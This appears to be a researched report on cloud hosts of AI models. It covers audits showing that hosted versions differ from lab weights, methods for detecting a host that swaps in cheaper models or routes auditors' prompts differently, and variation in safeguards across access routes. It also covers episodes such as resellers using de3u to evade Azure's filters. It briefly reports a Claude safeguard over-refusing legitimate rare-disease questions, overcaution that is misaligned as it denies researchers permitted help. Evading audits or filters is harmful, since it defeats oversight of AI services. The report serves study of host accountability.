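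Perplexity, an AI search company that also hosted Llama, failed every test. Its answers were too similar to one another. In three sample texts about a book of interviews, its version of Llama gave the same publisher and year each time, while the texts from Meta's weights varied.

In the commercial audits, the researchers compared each service with two references, the full-precision weights and a common half-precision version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They also tested the two smaller models on coding tasks and general instructions. Each audit cost less than $1.

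| Host | Llama services tested | Services that differed from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Google was not in the sample. Together, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says he did not share the work with it before publication.

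The test shows that Amazon's version of Llama was different, but not why. A host can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. It can also add a hidden watermark to the text or get a setting wrong. Amazon had a motive to serve Llama badly because it sold models of its own, but the test can't distinguish sabotage from cost-cutting or a bug. A different version also isn't always a worse one. On the coding tasks, the size of the difference in output was only moderately related to differences in accuracy.

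A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test can miss changes to a model. In simulations, it typically detected quantizing and watermarking about 77% of the time, but it detected one mild form of quantizing on Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

None of the prompts asked for anything harmful, so the audit provides little evidence about safeguards. But even with harmless prompts, the test might detect that a host had retrained a lab's model to refuse less. When the researchers retrained a Llama model slightly on computer code, its Wikipedia texts changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. The test would not detect that a host had removed or loosened a filter, because a filter doesn't change harmless answers.

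### Swapping one answer in ten

A host could also, deliberately or not, serve a different model from the one it advertises, such as a smaller one from the same family. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines this problem formally. A good audit has to detect the substitution without accusing honest providers, and it has to keep working when a provider takes countermeasures. A dishonest host might learn to recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

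A host might also cheat only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. An audit has to tolerate some variation because honest hosts differ in settings such as how much randomness they allow. Other tests that tolerated the same range of honest settings could not detect the swap at all from 200 requests. *API-TAIL* relies on a difference in how the answers change: a new setting shifts them all together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd under any setting. It scores each answer by how much more surprising it is than typical text from the advertised model.

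That calculation requires the advertised model's own probabilities. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for checking third-party hosts, also requires them, but from a trusted reference rather than the host. Anyone can compute them for Llama, but for Claude or GPT an outsider would need the lab's help. The lab is therefore best placed to audit its hosts, since it has the original model and can query the hosted copy through an ordinary customer account. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, released a tool for comparing other companies' versions of its K2 model with its own. The tool mainly checks whether the model calls other software correctly, which is not a test of safeguards.

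Outsiders can usually see only what an ordinary user sees. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify a model from the reasoning summaries that some services display, because methods based only on the style of the answers are easy to defeat.

The clearest evidence of deception comes from "shadow" resellers, which offer unofficial access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them, covering eight model configurations. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official models' on mathematics and science questions. The test prompts also included two standard sets of harmful requests. The researchers warn that passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, because it covers only the answers they sampled. These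 results are a poor guide to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have contracts with the labs and far more to lose.

Openly advertised services also vary. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of popular open-weight models mostly charged within 5% of the official price but differed much more in speed. The hosts also differed in the maximum prompt length they accepted, so a customer would learn little about their service by comparing prices.

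### Safeguards outside the weights

A lab trains a model to refuse some requests, but much of the protection comes from filters and hidden instructions around the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's o4-mini on Microsoft's Azure, where Azure's filter rejected the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before the model could answer. The paper counts this as a refusal. The filter protects an Azure customer in that case, but the result doesn't show what o4-mini would have done without it.

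*RefusalBench* (2026), which sent biology prompts to 18 leading models, argues that its results reflect the route used to reach a model more than the model's weights. It also warns against treating a high refusal rate as a sign of safety. Half of the models gave partial answers to prompts with both good and bad uses, which a simple count of refusals misses. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), reached Claude through Bedrock and GPT through OpenAI's own service, so the host could partly explain any difference in their refusal rates.

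The service a customer gets can also differ from its documentation. According to Anthropic's release documents, Claude Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) logged 1,945 refusals through an API, the interface that software uses to call a model, and found that the requests failed with no sign of the older model. On one set of questions about rare diseases, so few answers got through that the score measured the filter rather than the model. The safeguard was stricter in these tests than the documents suggested, which is a problem for doctors and researchers with legitimate questions.

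Most tests that directly compare two ways of accessing the same model use a lab's chatbot and its API. They show large differences even when no outside host or commercial rival is involved.

- *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, where it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way.
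- *Not the Same Protector* (2026) ran each test 30 times on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. One protective response, which the study calls safety confirmation, never appeared through the bare API. It appeared in 4 to 22 of the 30 runs by voice, depending on the model, and in 0 to 28 by text.
- *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured accuracy, not safety. All seven systems did worse through the chat interface across nine benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 19 percentage points, whereas two successive versions of GPT differed by an average of 4.5 points across the nine.

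The reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5 makes it hard to test one route and adjust the result for another. These findings should also make a lab slow to accuse a host. If OpenAI's own products differ this much, a gap between Claude on Bedrock and Claude from Anthropic could easily have an innocent cause. Even when one company runs both products, the cause of a difference can be hard to establish. *OVERT* (2025), a study of image generators, could only speculate that OpenAI had set stricter filters on the web version of DALL-E 3 than on the API because the public used it.

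### The voting tests of 2024 and 2026

Anthropic has twice had to explain why Claude did badly on questions about public affairs. In 2024 Proof News, a news outlet, asked Claude through the API whether climate change was a hoax, and Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". Anthropic's chatbot firmly rejected the hoax claim. Anthropic and Meta had already told the outlet that the election safeguards on their chatbots were not in their APIs. Companies building products on the APIs therefore had to supply their own safeguards, though they may not have known they needed to.

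*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services. The non-profit group that Gardner founded commissioned the study. In a sample from October, before the American midterm elections in November 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

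NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers did part of their work through an API. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the testers replied that they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

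The testers' reply fairly answers the claim that the API explains Claude's entire error rate. It is less useful for judging a smaller effect, because neither Bot Mutiny's account of NPR's story nor Gardner's summary gives the number of answers compared. A tester needs about 460 answers from each route to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of one in three from one in four.

Copilot made more errors than ChatGPT in the study, but that does not show that Azure delivers a worse GPT than OpenAI does. Although Microsoft has long built Copilot on OpenAI's models, the study tested finished products, which may use different models, search engines and instructions.

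### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

A cloud firm can also publish safety scores for the models it sells. Microsoft announced such a ranking in June 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Microsoft Introduces AI Model Safety Rankings to Guide Developer Choices on Azure*). Microsoft runs the tests itself, but on public sets of questions.

| Test | What it measures | Microsoft's own filters |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often a model complies with harmful requests, including requests about cybercrime and weapons | Off |
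| ToxiGen | How well a model recognises hateful text | Off |
| WMDP | How much a model knows about biology, chemistry and hacking that could help an attacker | On, but they don't target these subjects |

With the filters off, HarmBench compares the models fairly but does not show what a Foundry customer receives. The test is also easy, because Microsoft uses direct requests without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. A model that refuses a blunt request for malware but complies when the user calls it a training exercise could still get an excellent score.

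A high WMDP score counts against a model because it indicates more knowledge of dangerous facts, so a capable model with strong safeguards can look worse than a weak model with none. Microsoft's separate quality ranking rewards knowledge of chemistry, so the same knowledge can raise a model there and lower it in the WMDP ranking. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that no single public benchmark can represent the safety of a whole system.

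Microsoft describes a single method for scoring every model on the leaderboard, including its own. Its choice of models is less neutral, because it gives priority to those it sells directly, which include OpenAI's models but not Claude. A lab that suspected favouritism would need to check both the scores and which models Microsoft left out.

### The comparison nobody has published

Very little of this evidence concerns the three large clouds. Gao and colleagues compared Llama on Amazon and Microsoft with the original model, using harmless prompts. None of the later studies compares how often a lab's model refuses requests or resists jailbreaks across Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry and the lab's own service. No published figure shows how much protection a customer gains or loses by changing hosts for Claude or GPT, the models that matter most here.

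*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, with web search on and off, and ran every safety prompt three times in each of the four conditions. It kept each route's default settings to test what users actually get. A tester could easily adapt this design to compare one version of Claude on four services, adding jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The harmless requests are needed because a host could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

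The number of requests needed is a bigger problem. If one host's safeguards fail on 1% of harmful requests and another's fail on 2%, a tester needs to send each host about 2,300 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this twofold difference. Thousands of requests for malware look like an attack, and a host could suspend the tester's account under its terms. An independent tester would therefore need the host's permission. The host would then know when the test was happening and could apply stricter safeguards than usual.

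Sending the same prompts to the host's own model would also test for a double standard, but the result could be ambiguous. If Claude had weaker safeguards on Bedrock than Amazon's Nova, Amazon might have neglected them, or Anthropic might have chosen looser ones.

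## Episodes in which cloud firms used their power or held back

Tests can show how well a cloud firm's safeguards normally work, but not whether the firm would stand up to a lab it partly owns or cut off a customer who pays well. The evidence on that is a small set of episodes, most of which became public through a lawsuit, a leak or a political dispute.

| Episode | Role most at work | Effect on safety oversight |
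|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Host, and seller of its own product | Weaker: it went around a joint review board |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's board, 2023 | Investor and host | Probably weaker: the directors who dismissed the chief executive lost |
| SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, 2026 | Host and competitor | Unclear: a safety right that may not be in the contract |
| Amazon removes Parler, 2021 | Host | Stronger, at some cost to open debate |
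| Microsoft sues resellers of stolen access, 2024–25 | Host | Stronger |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Host | Stronger, but late and prompted by reporters |
| Microsoft lists DeepSeek and Grok, 2025 | Host and competitor | Mixed |
| The Pentagon excludes Claude, 2026 | Host and investor | Mixed: the hosts protected sales, not the lab's limits |

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process for their joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft wrote that staff gave the board detailed records of how they had found, measured and reduced a model's risks. The board had reviewed several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran a separate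 review of each product, though no government required any of these steps.

Microsoft itself bypassed the board in 2022 when it tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine on users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam about a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March after months of safety work, so the test probably gave the public access to the model while that work was still going on.

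Microsoft's account of the test changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may be accurate about the start of the tests, but it left out the later use of GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company afterwards confirmed that they had.

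It is less clear how much harm the test did. Users in India seem to have received disturbing replies from the chatbot in November 2022 (Fortune, 2023), but nobody has shown publicly that GPT-4 wrote those replies. About three months later, Microsoft introduced the chatbot more widely and it told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Accounts of who knew about the test at OpenAI also conflict. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell the lab's leaders, but also that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not mention it at a board meeting. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after that meeting.

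Microsoft could do this because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the models on its own servers. It was also in a hurry to challenge Google in search. The joint board could review only what a partner chose to bring to it, and OpenAI had no technical way to stop a release inside Bing.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. She testified for a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns a competing lab, accused OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that none was necessary, Piedmont Exedra reported.

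The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the suit was about OpenAI's charitable mission and the money made from it, so the verdict does not settle whether the lab skipped a review. A joint board would be harder to bypass if neither company could run a model in any product until the board approved it.

### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

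On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive, warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff, named Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stands for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). These details come from GeekWire, a Seattle news site that read more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

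Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and promised shares would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in the lab. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced on Sunday night that he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Two days later OpenAI announced Altman's return.

Nadella's explanations indicate that Microsoft, as OpenAI's investor and host, was protecting an asset. According to California Insider, he testified that OpenAI's employees were planning to leave en masse and that he didn't want them to start a separate company or be hired away by recruiters. He said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors.

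Nadella also complained that he couldn't get a clear answer from the board about why it had acted. Its members cited Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", a lack of candour and concerns about safety procedures, but Nadella was unconvinced. His complaint was reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars at stake can hardly support a safety decision that nobody will explain to it. But he prepared to hire OpenAI's staff without waiting for an explanation.

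Microsoft then helped choose the board's successors. On November 21 Altman asked Nadella, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, for their views on candidates. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud, according to unredacted messages described by GeekWire. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and later acknowledged in court that he did so because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

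Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, "too risky", but Summers still joined the board. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, though it was unlikely to do so at that point. Courthouse News notes that three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman resigned. Microsoft also pushed for the observer's seat that it held until July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

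The episode probably weakened oversight of OpenAI. The non-profit board's strongest check was its power to dismiss the chief executive, and after that weekend any director knew that using it could drive the staff to leave. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. However, the board later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs its safety committee.

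People disagree about how much Microsoft mattered. The staff were angry with the board before Nadella made any public offer, and many could have found work at other labs. But Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at once, with matching pay and access to the computing they already used, removed the main risk of threatening to leave. That fits the CMA's view that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help.

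### Revenue targets and an unused safety veto

Musk's lawsuit also produced evidence of slower pressure from Microsoft. According to notes Murati wrote in 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said the lab must reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. This account of what Nadella and Scott said is second-hand, and a chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has a reason to attribute the target to an investor.

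Nadella's own messages are better evidence, though milder. In January 2023 Altman asked him when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". The exchange shows an investor's ordinary interest in speed and doesn't concern safety. That interest could become a problem if a lab ever had to choose between meeting a deadline and testing for another month.

Microsoft had one formal veto over OpenAI. It had provided 85% of the investors' money in 2019, so OpenAI needed its consent for "major decisions" such as changing the company's structure. Microsoft could therefore have required safety measures in return for approving OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. The documents that GeekWire describes show that the two companies negotiated mainly over price. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's own bankers valued it at $353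 billion. OpenAI made its best-known safety commitments to Delaware's attorney general, not to Microsoft.

The record is incomplete, since Musk's side chose many of the exhibits to support its case. Microsoft may have raised safety concerns in unrecorded calls or in documents that nobody filed. Still, the lawyers who searched its files wanted to show that Microsoft controlled the lab. A demand from Microsoft to delay a model would have helped them, but the accounts of the trial mention none.

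### SpaceX as Anthropic's landlord

Elon Musk, who owns SpaceX, has made the unusual public claim that he can take chips away from a lab on safety grounds. SpaceX is not one of the three cloud firms, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also competed with Anthropic, because it had bought Musk's own lab, xAI, which makes the Grok models and continued to run on a second machine, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

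Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. He now wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff to learn how they ensured that Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. Willison, a software developer, reproduced the posts on his blog. In them, Musk also promised to rent computing to AI companies that take "the right steps", and said SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim its chips if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

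Roytburg (2026) points out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the companies' announcement did not mention the right Musk claimed, and that nobody outside the companies knows whether it is in the contract. As Musk worded it, the right would apply only once the AI had done harm, not when a test showed that it might. He also did not say who would judge what counts as harm to humanity.

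SpaceX may not need a safety clause to take its machines back from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later wrote that the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX might want the machines back "if compute gets super tight". The larger deal in Anthropic's October filing has the same notice period. A safety right would mainly let SpaceX act faster. If SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, were short of chips, the right would also give it a more respectable reason for taking them.

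The rent gives SpaceX a reason not to withdraw. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year by withdrawing. An analyst whom Roytburg interviewed thought that Musk simply did not want billions of dollars' worth of chips to sit idle.

The arrangement still has one safety advantage over Anthropic's long contracts with the three cloud firms, because a host that can lawfully leave on three months' notice can make credible demands. Musk's visit to Anthropic before the lease was also a kind of inspection, but he published no standard that the lab had to meet, and he stood to gain a customer by approving it.

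### Amazon removes Parler

The clearest case of a cloud firm removing a customer predates the AI boom. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon told Parler that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged or incited violence, and that Parler could not control such content. Amazon gave about a day's notice and shut off the service on the night of January 10.

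Parler sued the next day. It claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, another AWS customer, to remove a competitor, and that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21 Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal court in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, she called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". Amazon did not host Twitter's main service, so it had not treated two similar customers differently. She also found that the contract allowed Amazon to act at once when a customer broke its rules.

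The ruling was preliminary, and Parler dropped the federal case in March to sue in a state court. But the episode is still evidence that a host can remove a large customer within days and withstand an immediate legal challenge. Cloud firms' current terms for AI give them similar freedom.

Amazon's interests were unusually simple. It ran no social network and had no stake in Parler, so concern for its reputation explains the ban better than competition or ownership does. Apple and Google had just removed Parler's app from their stores, and Amazon's employees were calling for it to act. Critics therefore asked why Amazon had acted on weeks of reports only after the Capitol attack. The digital-rights group EFF worried more generally about companies deep in the internet's infrastructure deciding which speech stays online.

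Parler is a poor guide to AI for two reasons. First, its posts were public, so Amazon and a judge could read them without opening a customer's private data, whereas a customer's prompts to an AI model are private. Second, the interruption was itself a heavy penalty for Parler, because a social network loses users every day it is down, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned in mid-February with a smaller host. Being cut off is a lighter penalty for someone who uses a model to write malware, because they only need to find another account.

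### Microsoft and the stolen keys

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' credentials to reach the Azure OpenAI Service. The credentials were API keys, strings of characters that identify a paying customer to the software. According to the complaint that Microsoft filed in a federal court in Virginia that December, the group worked roughly as follows:

1. Its members collected keys that belonged to real companies. Microsoft did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them.
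2. They wrote a program called de3u, which let people make images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing code, and which helped them evade Azure's filters.
3. They routed the requests through a server of their own, so that the traffic appeared to come from the companies whose keys they had taken.
4. They sold or shared this access with others, who used it to make forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities.

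Microsoft cancelled the stolen credentials and, with the court's permission, seized a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four men in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as members of a network it called Storm-2139. It also said some suspected members had emailed its lawyers to blame one another.

This was good policing by a host, and no lab could easily have done it alone, since Microsoft held both the account records and the traffic. Microsoft also did more than close accounts, which would have left the group free to use the next batch of stolen keys. However, we can learn little from this case about conflicts of interest. The offenders were stealing from paying customers and embarrassing Microsoft, so stopping them served both its commercial and safety interests. Microsoft had almost nothing to lose by acting, whereas the host in the example of the million-dollar customer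 hesitated because a ban would cost it $240,000.

A lawsuit also has limited reach, because the four named defendants were outside the United States and similar resellers can start again with new software. Microsoft has published no figures showing whether theft of access fell.

### An Israeli unit that Microsoft could not see

Microsoft could see much less of what a customer was doing when that customer stored its own files. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit had reportedly collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank and held much of the material in the Netherlands. The Guardian worked on the report with +972 Magazine and Local Call, two news outlets that cover Israel and Palestine.

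In May, after earlier reports and staff protests, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

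In the second review, investigators read Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between employees. Like the first review, it did not open the customer's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not look at because of its privacy promises.

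Microsoft's withdrawal came seven weeks after the report. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data within days of publication and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft enforced its rule only after the recordings had left its cloud. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity services.

The outcome gives some support to advocates of host oversight. Microsoft acted against a government customer on principle and gave up some revenue, though critics inside the company thought it had done far too little. The episode is weaker evidence that hosts can detect misuse. For years Microsoft had the bill, the storage location and its own engineers' correspondence, but it did not ask the right question until journalists had. A host can see from usage that a customer has grown very large, but it usually needs someone with direct knowledge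 to reveal what the customer is doing.

Microsoft could have found the recordings sooner only by searching a customer's private files, and hospitals and banks would reasonably refuse to use a cloud that did so. A narrower rule might have worked, such as requiring Microsoft to ask unusually large intelligence customers what they planned to use its cloud for before signing the contract, when it had the most bargaining power.

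### DeepSeek in nine days, Grok 4 in twelve weeks

A host also uses its power when it decides which models to list. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong and inexpensive model. Microsoft added R1 to its Foundry catalogue nine days later, saying the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Two days after that, researchers at Cisco reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried. They tested the model without a host's filters, so more of these requests may have been blocked on Foundry.

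On the day of the listing, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed the activity the previous autumn and told OpenAI. Defenders of the combined roles hope that hosts will watch for misuse of their partners' models and warn them, as Microsoft did here. Microsoft then sold the model of the lab it suspected, perhaps because its customers could get the model elsewhere.

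In May 2025 Smith told a US Senate committee that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app, because it feared propaganda and Chinese access to data. The app sends data to DeepSeek's servers, while the DeepSeek model on Foundry runs on Microsoft's, so banning one and offering the other conflict less than they seem to. Smith also said that Microsoft had changed the model itself to remove harmful effects, but he didn't explain how. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a version that Microsoft had retrained and published in April. Customers need to know if a host has altered a model that it sells under the original name, because the maker ran its safety tests on the unaltered version.

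Microsoft took about twelve weeks after the release of xAI's Grok 4 to make it generally available. It had begun selling Grok 3 in May 2025, days after the Grok chatbot on X raised claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Azure version had tighter controls than the one on X. In July the chatbot praised Hitler, a day before xAI released Grok 4. The Verge reported that Microsoft had planned to offer the new model promptly but became cautious after its own testers got bad results, and at first let only selected customers try it. Microsoft made the model generally available at the end of September.

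This may be the closest public example of a cloud firm delaying another lab's model on safety grounds. Microsoft had no known stake in the lab, whose owner was suing Microsoft. Claude, made by a lab in which Microsoft invested that November, reached Foundry without a safety evaluation by Microsoft. Microsoft had reasons to be stricter with Grok, though a sceptic could see the difference as favouring a partner over an opponent. Grok had just failed in public, and Claude had not. Microsoft also sells Grok directly but treats Claude as another company's product, so Grok put Microsoft's reputation at greater risk.

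Microsoft's motives look mixed in the DeepSeek case too. R1 competed with the OpenAI models that earned Microsoft money, yet Microsoft listed it very quickly rather than shutting it out. A firm that earns its margin on computing may care more about offering every popular model than about protecting one supplier.

### When the Pentagon excluded Claude

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the lab set the safety limit and a customer tried to remove it. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply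 Label* (2026).

Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had generally reserved for threats from foreign adversaries. He also asserted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the lab. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up either their military contracts or their dealings with a lab in which they had invested billions of dollars. Amazon and Microsoft did not initially respond to reporters' requests for comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

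The formal notice was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Fortune, 2026). The day after Anthropic received the notice, Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and that Claude could remain available to every customer except the Department of War. Google and Amazon soon took the same position, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Amazon added that it was helping customers with military work move to alternatives on its own cloud.

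The hosts' reading of the order probably helped Anthropic more than a statement of support. Nearly half of its revenue at the time came from sales through the three firms, so losing those sales would have made its refusal ruinous. By contrast, its Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. Investment stakes and resale fees gave all three firms a reason to find a lawful way to keep selling Claude, and this financial interest helped Anthropic keep a safety rule.

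The cloud firms did not defend the rule. Their assurances came from spokespeople and concerned availability, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. An industry council whose members include Microsoft and Google wrote to the department about the designation, according to AppleInsider, which let them object without confronting an important customer alone. Amazon also had another reason to stay calm, because a military customer that replaced Claude with another model on AWS would still pay AWS.

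Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Court | Statute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the designation provisionally on March 26, 2026; found it unlawful in August |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25, 2026 |

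The San Francisco judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since officials had kept negotiating with the lab and were discussing using its newer Mythos model.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In the spring it declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic was considering further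 review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The department's March 6 order gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended about three weeks before the ruling. The victory in one court has not restored Claude to military systems, because the other designation stands.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. If a supplier's limits on use can help justify excluding it, a cloud firm that refused a military customer on safety grounds might also be excluded. Microsoft took little risk of that kind when it cut off services to a foreign military unit, but doing the same to the Pentagon could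 be much riskier.

### The cases that nobody hears about

These episodes became public for reasons mostly unrelated to how typical they are. Reporters exposed the Israeli unit, Musk's lawsuit made Microsoft's messages public, and the Pentagon announced its dispute with Anthropic on social media. Microsoft appears in most of the episodes partly because it backed OpenAI early and because a wealthy litigant pursued it. Google, which has the strongest models of the three, hardly appears. That could mean it behaved well, it rarely used its power, or nobody obtained its documents.

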